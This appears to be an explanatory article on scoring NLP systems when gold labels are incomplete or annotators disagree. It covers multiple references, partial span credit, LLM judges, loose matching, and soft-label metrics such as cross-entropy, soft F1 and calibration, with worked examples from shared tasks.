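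SQuAD compares an answer with every reference for the question, takes the highest F1, and then averages over questions. Suppose one annotator wrote "movement of the monsoon trough", another wrote only "monsoon trough", and a system gives the shorter answer. If the benchmark has only the longer reference, which is four words without "the", precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. If it also has the shorter reference, the system scores 1.0 on that question.

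Since only the best match counts, another reference can raise a score but never lower it. Results with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions. SQuAD estimated human performance, an F1 of 86.8 out of 100, by scoring one annotator's answer against the others, so people had one reference fewer than the models did. *MeeQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions from meetings, points this out and removes the models' advantage by leaving out each reference in turn, taking the best match among the others, and averaging the results. If a model's best match among five references scores 1.0 and its second best 0.67, its score becomes (4 × 1.0 + 0.67) / 5, or 0.93.

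Extra references help when careful annotators give different answers and a single gold label would keep only one. They don't fix label errors, and can increase their effect on scores, because a wrong reference becomes one more acceptable answer and a model that repeats it gets full marks. Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "not guilty", the answer "guilty" scores 0.67, the same as "monsoon trough" did.

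A benchmark also needs a rule for combining the references when annotators disagree about whether a question has an answer. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the rule for QuAC, a benchmark of question-and-answer dialogues. If at least half of the references are marked "no answer", the model must abstain to get credit. Otherwise the scorer removes those references, so a model that abstains gets no credit even if two of five annotators agreed with it.

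For more open-ended tasks, no realistic number of references is enough. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) asked crowdworkers to correct 52 short sentences by language learners. They estimated from the variety of answers that each sentence has about 1,350 possible corrections, most of them rare. Other workers judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time. With 20 references per sentence, a perfect corrector would match one of them exactly only about half the time. With two references, the usual number on their test set, it would have an F0.5 (a version of F1 that favours precision) of 0.42. Two existing systems scored higher than that by making few changes.

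When the references omit valid corrections, a system can score better by leaving probable errors alone. Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 70% chance of finding a valid correction, but the references contain only a quarter of the valid corrections. If the system corrects the phrase, it matches a reference 17.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.25). If it leaves the phrase alone, it is right 20% of the time.

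### Partial credit for spans

Partial credit deals with a narrower problem, spans that nearly match the gold. In 1993, the fifth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-5), a competition in extracting information from text, counted a near match as half correct when computing both precision and recall (Chinchor and Sundheim, *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*). Its answer key could also list optional and alternative answers, and the scoring software prompted a person to decide some borderline cases.

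*SemEval-2013 Task 9* (Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo, 2013), a competition in finding drug names, scored every system in four ways that researchers still use. The next table applies them to the earlier sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". Suppose a system marks "U.N." correctly, marks "official Ekeus" as the person, and finds "Baghdad" but calls it an organisation. The system and the reference labels each have three spans, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the total credit divided by three.

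| Match category | What has to match | U.N. | Ekeus | Baghdad | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Boundaries and type | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Exact | Boundaries only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Partial | Boundaries only, half credit for an overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Type | Type, with some overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The choice of matching category can change which run ranks first. In the drug competition, a run from the University of Turku came seventh under strict matching, with an F1 of 0.648 against 0.715 for the leader. Under type matching, the same run came first, with 0.777 against 0.748. It was good at recognising what kind of drug a text mentioned but worse at marking where the name began and ended.

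"Partial F1" also has more than one meaning. *ProgGen* (2024), which uses language models to generate training data for name recognition, gives half credit for an overlap only if the type is right, so the example would score 0.50. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) equates partial matching with a rule that ignores the type and counts any overlap as correct, so the example would score 1.00.

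The standard objection to partial credit is that nothing in the data determines how much a near match is worth. Manning noted that machine-learning researchers dislike scoring systems with "very arbitrary-looking constants". The choice of constant can change which system scores higher. Suppose a text has 100 gold spans. System A marks 80 of them, all exactly right, for an F1 of 0.89. System B marks 100 spans, of which 75 are exact and 25 overlap a gold span. B scores 0.875 if an overlap earns half credit, which puts it behind A, but 0.90 if an overlap earns 0.6, which puts it ahead. *MUC-7 Test Scores* records that MUC had dropped partial credit by its seventh competition.

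*Evaluating Sequence Labeling on the basis of Information Theory* (Amigó, Álvarez-Mellado and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the constant with weights based on a principle. It lists eleven properties that a span metric should have and shows that none of the existing metrics it examines has them all. MUC, for instance, gives the same half credit whatever the span's length, although missing "York" in "New York" loses more information than missing "mind" in "Eternal sunshine of the spotless mind". In the paper's own metric, the first word of a span carries one unit of information, the second a half, the third a third and so on, unless word frequencies are available to refine these values. Leaving aside the information in the span's type, a system that misses "York" loses a third of the span's information, and one that misses "mind" loses about 7%. The weights follow from a stated assumption,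 but other researchers could choose different properties, and the metric still compares a system's output with only one set of gold spans.

Partial credit softens the double penalty for boundary errors, which also reduces the advantage of leaving out a name when a system is uncertain about it. But it still penalizes equally valid boundaries. If the gold includes "human" in the name of a gene and a system reasonably leaves it out, the system loses half a point. Partial credit also doesn't help when a name is missing from the gold. Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, addresses the double penalty differently, using separate error types for wrong boundaries and wrong labels so that each faulty span counts as one error.

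A metric's code may also fail to match its definition. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that the original evaluation of their personal-information benchmark reported a "partial match" score equal to the exact-match score in all 24 blocks of results. The code located each predicted span by searching for its exact text, so a partial overlap could hardly ever occur. The benchmark in effect had three matching rules instead of the four it claimed, and only someone who read the code could discover this.

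Even strict scoring depends on such details. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, traced a failed replication on CoNLL-2003 to two scorers that handled malformed label sequences differently. One scorer gave F1 scores about 0.5 points higher, more than many gaps between leading models on that benchmark.

### Checking the model's answers afterwards

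Researchers can ask people to check the models' answers instead of guessing in advance which ones to accept. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022) did this for entity linking, in which a system finds names in a text and links each to its Wikipedia page. They used two models and eight benchmarks. Crowdworkers saw the labels for a document and could accept each one, change its link or remove it. They checked the gold labels the same way, as if a third model had produced them.

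Workers accepted most of the models' labels on every benchmark, and often a larger share of them than of the gold labels. Depending on the benchmark, between 10% and 70% of the accepted entities were missing from the gold labels. ACE2004 had 257 gold labels, while one model proposed 1,675, so that model's precision could not have exceeded about 15% even if it had found every gold label. Ding and colleagues suggest that the original annotators may have been inattentive. Some of the gaps could also be deliberate, if a benchmark's guidelines covered fewer kinds of entity than the workers were willing to accept.

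An annotator who labels from scratch has to pick one answer, while a checker only decides whether an answer is acceptable, so several can pass. This corrects much of the distortion caused by missing gold labels and arbitrary boundaries. But seeing a suggestion biases people towards it, as happened when crowdworkers could see GPT-4's themes. The workers in this study differed considerably over what was good enough, and only one worker checked each model's labels for a document. Any leniency also applied to the gold labels, so the comparison between models and gold is more trustworthy than the high scores.

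Checkers also can't accept an answer that nobody proposed. Ding and colleagues did not let workers add entities, and measured recall against all the labels that workers had accepted from any of the three sources, so entities that all three missed were not counted. Recall measured this way also depends on which systems are compared. If a model has 80 of the 100 accepted labels, its recall is 0.80. If another system then contributes 25 new accepted labels, the first model's recall drops to 0.64, although its output is unchanged.

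Language models now do much of this checking, because they can read every answer at little cost. *Judge's Verdict* found that some agree with human annotators as closely as other humans do. But a judge that makes mistakes is in effect another faulty set of gold labels. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system whose answers are right 70% of the time then scores 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 75.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 88.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13.

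The ranking of two systems stays the same as long as the judge treats both alike. It can change if the judge accepts a larger share of one system's mistakes, perhaps because it would make the same ones. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both systems. If it also accepts half of the wrong answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, but only a tenth of those from a system that is right 85% of the time, the weaker system scores 86% and the better one 82%.

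Evidence from 2026 shows that model judges can make both kinds of mistake. The model that audited *RealCompanion* was too harsh until the researchers corrected its instructions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two recent models were too lenient on ImageNet-A. They flagged 4.0% of the labels they checked as wrong, while the blind human check flagged about 10%. Those two models were checking photographs, and judges of text may do better or worse. A team can estimate its own judge's two error rates by having people recheck a random sample of its verdicts for each system. As the ImageNet audits showed, though, those rates may not carry over to other material.

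### Loose matching

Loose matching takes less work than checking answers by hand, because a program accepts any answer close enough to the gold label. *Med7* (2020), a system that extracts drug information from health records, illustrates the need for it. The gold labels sometimes marked "for 3 weeks" as the duration of a treatment and sometimes only "3 weeks", so exact matching would penalise a model for following either convention. *Med7* reports a strict score, which gives partial matches a weight of 0, and a lenient score, which gives them a weight of 1. Reporting both at least avoids having to justify a weight in between.

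For some tasks, much of the score depends on loose matching. *FRaN-X* (2025), which presents a tool for labeling the roles of people and groups in a text, reports that 15% to 25% of the tool's matches counted only because of fuzzy matching. The paper treats fuzzy matching as essential for a fair evaluation, which is reasonable if the differences are minor. But loose rules can also count real errors as correct. A common rule accepts any span that overlaps a gold span of the same type. *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024), a survey, notes that under this rule "Cook sold his Texas" would count as a correct match for "Tim Cook". A system could get credit for a name by marking the entire sentence around it.

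The matching procedure needs limits for the same reason. *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026), an audit of systems that extract facts from cybersecurity reports, treats two names as the same if one contains the other or they share at least half of the shorter name's word stems. It credits each gold fact only once and matches predictions only with gold facts from the same report. Pooling 149 reports before matching raised F1 by about 0.03 for both systems tested, because a prediction from one report could match a gold fact from another.

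Looser scoring rules also don't remove a bias in how the gold labels were made. Kulshreshtha and colleagues rescored their two annotators, ignoring type. Annotator A still lost 3.9 points when the expert labels replaced the shipped ones, compared with 5.0 under strict scoring, and A's lead over B changed by 2.8 points instead of 3.0. That rule still required exact boundaries, so one that accepted overlaps might have removed more of the bias.

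### Leaving out disputed items

Researchers can also drop the items on which annotators disagree. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) collected five reference answers for each test question and left out questions with a human F1 below 40 out of 100, because people's answers had so little in common. This removed about 10% of the questions. Choi and colleagues read the excluded questions and found that many were of low quality. They also published scores with every question included.

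Excluding disputed items protects the score from labels decided by a narrow vote, but it makes the test easier, because models often get these items wrong. In the earlier example, three annotators judged 1,000 posts. Forty posts got three votes for "abusive", 30 got two, 30 got one and 900 got none, so excluding the disputed posts would remove the 60 with one or two votes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
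|---|---|---|
| Flags among posts with three votes / two / one / none | 36 / 21 / 9 / 4 | 37 / 15 / 5 / 3 |
| F1 against the majority vote, all posts | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| F1 without the disputed posts | 0.90 | 0.925 |

Both scores rise by about a tenth without any change to the models, and the order reverses. Model 1 was ahead because it sided with the majority on more of the disputed posts, which the second test doesn't measure. The first test is closer to the work of a moderation team that has to decide on every post, including the disputed ones. Scoring against the share of annotators who chose each label would keep those posts without treating one label as the only right answer.

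Excluding disputed posts also removes less disagreement than it seems to. With three votes per post, many posts that would divide a larger group get three matching votes and stay in the test. Posts that all three annotators got wrong in the same way also stay in, and they make up a larger share of the test once the disputed posts are gone.

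## How can a model be scored against all the annotators instead of one label?

Scoring a model against every annotator's vote keeps disputed items in the test without picking one right answer for each. The Learning With Disagreements competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, have used two approaches. In the soft-label approach, a model predicts the share of annotators who will choose each class. In the perspectivist approach, it predicts the label each annotator will give. Both approaches assume, as Plank argues, that disagreement often carries information.

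### Comparing a prediction with the vote share

Suppose five annotators judge a post. A, B and C call it abusive, and D and E do not. The hard label is "abusive", and the soft label is 0.6 for "abusive" and 0.4 for "not abusive". Write P for the share of annotators who chose a class and Q for the probability that the model gives it. Two common metrics add up a term for each class of an item:

cross-entropy = −Σ P · ln Q

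Manhattan distance = Σ |P − Q|

Lower scores are better for both Manhattan distance and cross-entropy. Manhattan distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit and heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Kurniawan and colleagues took a different route and extended F1 itself to vote shares. Their soft micro F1 sums over all items and classes:

soft micro F1 = 2 · Σ min(P, Q) / Σ (P + Q)

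The smaller of P and Q is the overlap between the votes and the prediction, and it replaces the true positives. Any predicted probability above the vote share counts as a soft false positive, and any shortfall counts as a soft false negative. If all the values are 0 or 1, the formula gives ordinary micro F1. If each item has exactly one class, it gives what Kurniawan and colleagues call soft accuracy, which they interpret as the proportion of the vote distribution that the model predicts correctly. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the average Manhattan distance, so the two metrics always rank models in the same order.

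A fourth metric measures calibration, which is whether the probabilities match the votes on average. The usual method sorts the items into groups (bins) by the model's probability for one class and compares averages within each group:

calibration error = Σ (items in the group / all items) · |average probability − average vote share|

The next table shows scores for three predictions on the post with votes 3 to 2. For a single item, the calibration error is the gap between the model's probability and 0.6.

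| Model's probability of "abusive" | Matches the hard label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Calibration error | Soft micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Ordinary F1 treats the first two predictions as equally good and the third as a mistake. All four soft metrics rank the third above the first, because its probability of 0.4 is closer to the annotators' votes than the first's near-certainty.

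The table also shows that cross-entropy scores can't be compared between datasets with different levels of disagreement. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 here rather than 0, because the lowest possible value depends on how divided the annotators are. If all five had called the post abusive, a model that gave that label a probability of only 0.7 would have had a better score, 0.36.

Calibration has a different weakness, which appears only with several items. Suppose a model gives each of ten posts a score of 0.6 for "abusive". Five of the posts got all five annotators' votes for "abusive", and the other five got one vote each. The average vote share is 0.6, so the calibration error is 0, although the model is off by 0.4 on every post.

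Soft F1 can also score a single class, as ordinary F1 does for "abusive". In the earlier example with 1,000 posts and three annotators, 40 posts got three votes, 30 got two and 30 got one, so the vote shares add up to 70. Model 1 flagged 36, 21 and 9 of these posts, plus 4 others, for a total of 70. The overlap between its flags and the vote shares is 36 + 21 × ⅔ + 9 × ⅓ = 53, so its soft F1 is 2 × 53 / (70 + 70) = 0.757. Model 2 gets 0.749, so Model 1 is narrowly ahead, as it was against the majority vote. A model would have to give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers to score above 0.86 on these posts.

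### Predicting individual votes and finding contested items

For the perspectivist approach, suppose a system predicts that A, B and E will call the post abusive and that C and D will not. It is wrong about C and E, so its error rate is 2/5, or 0.40. Its predicted split is still 3 to 2, so its soft label is perfect. The error rate for a whole test is the average over items:

annotator error rate = average of (wrong predictions for the item / annotators of the item)

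Annotator-level F1 applies the ordinary formula to the same predictions. It scores the predictions about each annotator against that annotator's own labels, then averages the scores over annotators. Pooling the five votes on this one post gives two true positives (A and B), one false positive (E) and one false negative (C), for an F1 of 4/6, or 0.67.

Another metric, which Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) call Disagreement F1 in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measures whether a model can tell which items annotators disagree on. The positive class is "contested", meaning that the annotators were not unanimous. The scorer multiplies the predicted share by the number of annotators and rounds to a whole number of votes. For the post in the table, a prediction of 0.95 rounds to five votes out of five, so the model misses a contested item. A prediction of 0.40 gives two votes and counts as correct.

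A system can inflate its disagreement F1 by marking too many comments as contested. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, 34.1% of the comments are contested, so a system that marked every comment would score about 0.51. They therefore also report the share of comments that each system marks. Other researchers avoid the rounding by measuring the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how evenly the annotators split.

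### What the shared tasks found

The 2023 competition covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and offensive tweets, and 30 teams submitted predictions. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) used cross-entropy as the main metric and F1 as a secondary one. It also grouped the test items by how far the annotators agreed and reported F1 for the 14 best systems on each group. F1 dropped sharply as agreement fell. On the items that divided the annotators most evenly, the systems' hard labels were wrong 46% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the organisers had chosen the reference label at random when the votes tied.

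Teams ranked similarly on F1 and cross-entropy overall, but not on every dataset. On the misogyny data, the two systems with the highest F1 (84.8 out of 100) tied for 14th place on cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues found that the two metrics were moderately correlated on items with medium or high agreement and only weakly correlated on divisive items.

In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) dropped both F1 and cross-entropy for a competition with a soft-label task and a perspectivist task on four datasets. Two of the datasets asked annotators for ratings on a scale, and the Manhattan distance ignores how far apart two ratings are. In one example, four people rated the sarcasm of a "hi" said in reply to "hi!" as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of 1 to 6. The Manhattan distance is 1.5 for a prediction that everyone will say 2, and not much higher, at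 2.0, for a prediction that everyone will say 6. The organisers used the Wasserstein distance for these datasets. It measures how far along the scale the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones, and gives 0.75 for the first prediction and 4.25 for the second.

The top three systems overall first predicted each annotator's label, then calculated the vote shares from those predictions. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of each annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Its developers found that these examples helped a lot, while the annotators' age, gender and other personal details added almost nothing. Some teams with smaller models found such details useful.

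Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder when there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and the winner's error rate on it was 0.289, compared with 0.316 for always predicting the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Error rates were far lower on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything, but the leading systems also used those annotators' written explanations, which may partly reveal the labels. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new people's labels, which is what a company would usually need.

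### Do soft metrics lead to different conclusions?

In the final version of their study, published in March 2026, Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets with six metrics. Two of the simplest methods did best across the metrics. One trains on each annotator's vote as a separate example, and the other trains on the vote shares. Both beat training directly on a soft metric. The researchers reported in an earlier version that a model trained to maximise soft micro F1 on hate speech data gave every tweet the same prediction, which they attributed to class imbalance. Soft micro F1 favours common classes, as ordinary micro F1 does, so they also define a soft macro F1, which averages over classes.

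They prefer soft micro F1 partly because other measures can make a model look better than it is. If the annotators split evenly between two labels and the model predicts 80% to 20%, soft micro F1 is 0.70. A score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is above 0.9, which looks nearly perfect.

The same earlier version tested whether the metrics match human preferences. Practising lawyers had sorted descriptions of legal problems into 33 areas of law, and several models learned to predict the distribution of their votes. For a sample of texts from each model, lawyers saw the real and predicted distributions and chose the more accurate one, both or neither. The correlation between a model's score and how often lawyers chose its predictions was 0.61 for soft micro F1 and 0.69 for the Jensen-Shannon score, compared with 0.44 for ordinary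 micro F1. The rank correlation for soft micro F1 was only 0.38, and no metric's rank correlation was statistically significant. The researchers called the relationship modest. The lawyers also agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17), and the experiment covered only one task, so it gives weak support for choosing one soft metric over another.

To examine what a majority label hides, Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models in three ways and tested them on the combined test set of 1,347 comments. The table gives the average of the two models.

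| Trained on | Macro F1 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Vote shares | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| Each annotator's labels | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Training on the votes hardly changed F1 but brought the predictions somewhat closer to the annotators. Training on vote shares improved the match on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. Neither method reliably identified which comments were contested.

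OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers prompted without any training on the data, had a macro F1 of 0.799, and the best model trained on majority labels had 0.771. The scores were similar, but GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged comments such as religious advice on modest dress, while the trained models missed implicit sexism. Neither F1 nor soft metrics alone would reveal this difference, which the researchers found by reading the errors.

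### Arguments with an unstated part

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of F1 and soft metrics on a single task. The task is detecting enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. For example, one tweet argues that the covid vaccine doesn't work because vaccines aren't created in 24 hours, and the reader has to supply the premise that the covid vaccine was created in 24 hours. Readers often disagree about whether a text contains an enthymeme.

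The dataset has 1,482 English tweets about vaccination and immigration, each with votes from five annotators. The annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets. By majority vote, about a third of the tweets contain an enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk kept 148 tweets for the final test and used the other 1,334 for training and development. They fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on the majority labels or on the vote shares. In some versions they added information about the structure of the argument or about common themes, such as distrust of experts.

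None of this made a reliable difference to F1. After the cutoff was adjusted for the model trained on majority labels, every fine-tuned model had a macro F1 between 0.65 and 0.69. Increasing the training data from 300 tweets to 1,334 did not help either.

They then built a model that predicts the number of votes, called betabin. For each tweet, it gives two numbers, α and β, which describe a range of plausible values for the chance that a reader will see an enthymeme. The probability that k of the five annotators will vote for one is

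P(k) = C(5, k) · B(k + α, 5 − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of five, and B is the beta function. Training adjusts α and β to make the real vote counts as probable as possible. The average prediction, α / (α + β), serves as an ordinary probability for calculating F1.

The second number separates two situations that a single probability of 0.5 would combine. If α and β are both 20, the model predicts that annotators will be divided, with about a 60% chance that five of them split 3–2 one way or the other. If both are 1, every vote count from 0 to 5 is equally likely, so the prediction gives no information about how they will vote.

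| Metric | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares | Vote shares plus argument structure | Vote-count model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.627 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement | 0.058 | 0.172 | 0.115 | 0.282 |
| Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 0.339 | 0.323 | 0.346 | 0.282 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
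| Gap between unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.286 |

The first column gives the model's score with the standard cutoff of 0.5. With an adjusted cutoff, its macro F1 was 0.662. The last row is the difference between the average probabilities a model gives to the two kinds of unanimous tweet. Calibration is measured on the 1,334 development tweets, with each tweet scored by models that had not trained on it. The other rows use the 148 test tweets.

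The vote-count model's F1 is no better than the others', but its calibration error is less than a sixth of the vote-share model's. It also predicted the exact vote count more often, for 23.8% of tweets compared with 14.6%.

Most of this improvement came from uncontested tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk identified 158 tweets on which the vote-count model's probabilities were consistently closer to the votes than the other model's, and in 154 of them no annotator had seen an enthymeme. On tweets of this kind, the other model typically gave a probability of 0.47, just below the cutoff, while the vote-count model gave 0.17. Both predictions count as correct under F1. But a moderation system that acts on the probability would treat a tweet at 0.47 as borderline, although no annotator had seen an enthymeme in it.

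The evidence that the model is better at identifying contested tweets is weaker. The correlation rose from 0.172 to a still low 0.282 on the test tweets, but only to 0.209 on the much larger development set, and 15 tweets accounted for that whole gain. On those 15, the vote-count model's typical probability was 0.51 instead of 0.59, closer to how the annotators had split.

Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that F1 stopped rising because the task is a matter of interpretation. But disagreement doesn't cap F1 at the level of annotator agreement, and their results point to another cause. When all five annotators saw an enthymeme, at least one of the four main systems still got the tweet wrong 41% of the time. They also found that the models relied on visible signs of argument, such as a stated reason for a judgment, and were hesitant when the text lacked them. All the fine-tuned systems started from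 the same version of DeBERTa, so a different model might score higher. The test set is also small, with a margin of error on accuracy of about 7 or 8 points.

### A model that always hedges

A model can get a good soft score on contested posts by giving every post a probability of 0.5, regardless of its content. On the post with votes 3 to 2, this gives a Manhattan distance of 0.20 and a soft micro F1 of 0.90. A model that correctly favours "abusive" but gives it much too high a probability scores much worse.

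This strategy fails on unanimous items, where a prediction of 0.5 has a Manhattan distance of 1.0, so a test set should include plenty of them. Reporting the score of a constant prediction also helps, because a soft micro F1 of 0.75 looks better than it is without that baseline. On Bazaid and Zubiaga's test set, the best constant prediction had a Manhattan distance of 0.745, while the trained models averaged between 0.447 and 0.496. These distances correspond to a soft micro F1 of 0.63 for the constant prediction, which ignores the text, and 0.75 to 0.78 for the trained models.

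Metrics that measure whether a model treats items differently detect hedging directly. A model that always predicts 0.5 cannot rank contested items above clear ones, and the gap between its predictions for unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" items is zero. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested a related method called label smoothing, which makes every training label less certain by the same small amount. On a set of sentence pairs, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing and 0.643 with real vote shares. So the models trained on vote shares learned something about which items divide people.

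Different metrics can rank the same models differently. In Pastor and Oostdijk's results, the model trained on majority labels was the worst at locating contested tweets but had the largest gap between the two kinds of unanimous tweet. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in EXIST, a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, the best team under majority labels came between 14th and 16th under soft evaluation. Each metric measures something different, so these reversals don't mean that one of them is wrong. But a researcher who calculates six metrics can probably find one that favours a new model, so researchers should choose the metric before they see the results, based on how people will use the model. A team that sends divisive posts to human moderators needs good detection of contested items, while a team that has to remove or keep each post automatically still needs F1, or something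 like it, to score those decisions.

### Careless votes in the distribution

Soft labels count every vote equally, including mistakes. If four annotators reject a post and the fifth presses the wrong key, the soft label is 0.2, and a model that correctly predicts 0 loses points.

This affects the shared tasks too. The 2025 competition used the first-round labels of VariErr NLI, collected before the annotators reviewed their own answers. In the pair about the Jesuits, for example, the mistaken label "true" still has a 25% share of the labels. Much of the dataset's variation disappeared after the review, so a large part of what the systems had to predict was probably error.

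Pastor and Oostdijk propose a metric that uses each annotator's habits to look for unusual votes. It has three steps.

1. For every vote, calculate the model's "surprise", the distance between the vote (1 or 0) and the model's probability. If the model gives a tweet 0.2 and an annotator votes "yes", the surprise is 0.8.
2. Calculate how unusual the vote is for the person who cast it. This is 1 minus the share of the time that the annotator votes that way when the other four are split in the same way, leaving out the tweet in question.
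3. Compute the rank correlation between the two numbers over all votes. It is high if the model's largest errors fall on the votes that are most out of character.

When the other four annotators were unanimous, one annotator voted against them 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. A lone dissenting vote therefore scores 0.986 for unusualness if it comes from the first and 0.835 if it comes from the second. The model has no information about who cast which vote and makes only one prediction per tweet. The vote-count model had the highest correlation, 0.239, compared with 0.205 for the model trained on vote shares and 0.112 for the one trained on majority labels.

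The metric doesn't show whether a vote was wrong. A consistently careless annotator makes predictable mistakes that count as normal, while a careful annotator who notices something the others missed casts an unusual vote. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that an unusual vote isn't necessarily a lapse. The method also needs a long record of each annotator's votes, so it would be hard to use on the offensive tweets in the 2023 shared task, where more than 800 people supplied the labels and most judged few tweets.

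A more direct check is to ask annotators to label some items twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. If the changes were independent, at least one of the three votes would change on nearly a fifth of the comments. Some of the 34.1% of comments with split votes would become unanimous, and some unanimous ones would become split. Asking annotators to explain and review their labels, as VariErr NLI did, gives better evidence about which votes are mistakes, but it costs more. None of these methods helps when every annotator makes the same mistake, because the soft label is then as wrong as the hard one.

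### How many votes are enough?

With only a few annotators per item, the vote share is a rough estimate of what people in general would say. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post abusive, and a model predicts exactly 0.6. If five random annotators vote, the model's average Manhattan distance from the vote shares is 0.33, because exactly three of the five will vote "abusive" only about a third of the time. A model that predicts 0.5 would average 0.40, which is only slightly worse. With 100 annotators, the averages would be 0.08 and 0.20, a much clearer difference between the two models. Soft scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators per item are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

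The number of annotators needed also depends on the metric. Kohli made training labels from random samples of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. Training on all 100 votes instead of the majority label improved the models. About 10 annotators were enough to get 87% to 95% of that improvement in matching the distribution of votes, but identifying which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. These figures are for votes used in training, on one task with three classes. They don't show how many votes a test set needs, although the example with 60% suggests that five are too few to judge predictions on a single item.

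Most benchmarks fall well short of these numbers, and some don't release the votes at all. Bazaid and Zubiaga list five earlier Arabic datasets on sexism or misogyny, and only one, with 964 tweets, kept the individual labels. Another excludes every comment on which its annotators disagreed. Privacy can also prevent release. The legal data that Kurniawan and colleagues used could not be released because it came from real requests for help.

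Benchmark organisers who can't afford many votes on every item can collect them for a random part of the test set. Three votes on each of 1,000 items cost the same as 30 votes on each of 100. Those 100 items would be enough for a reasonable test of whether a model finds where annotators disagree, but they would give a much less precise F1, especially if positives are rare. F1 therefore calls for a large set with one carefully checked label per item, and the soft metrics for a smaller random subset with many votes per item.
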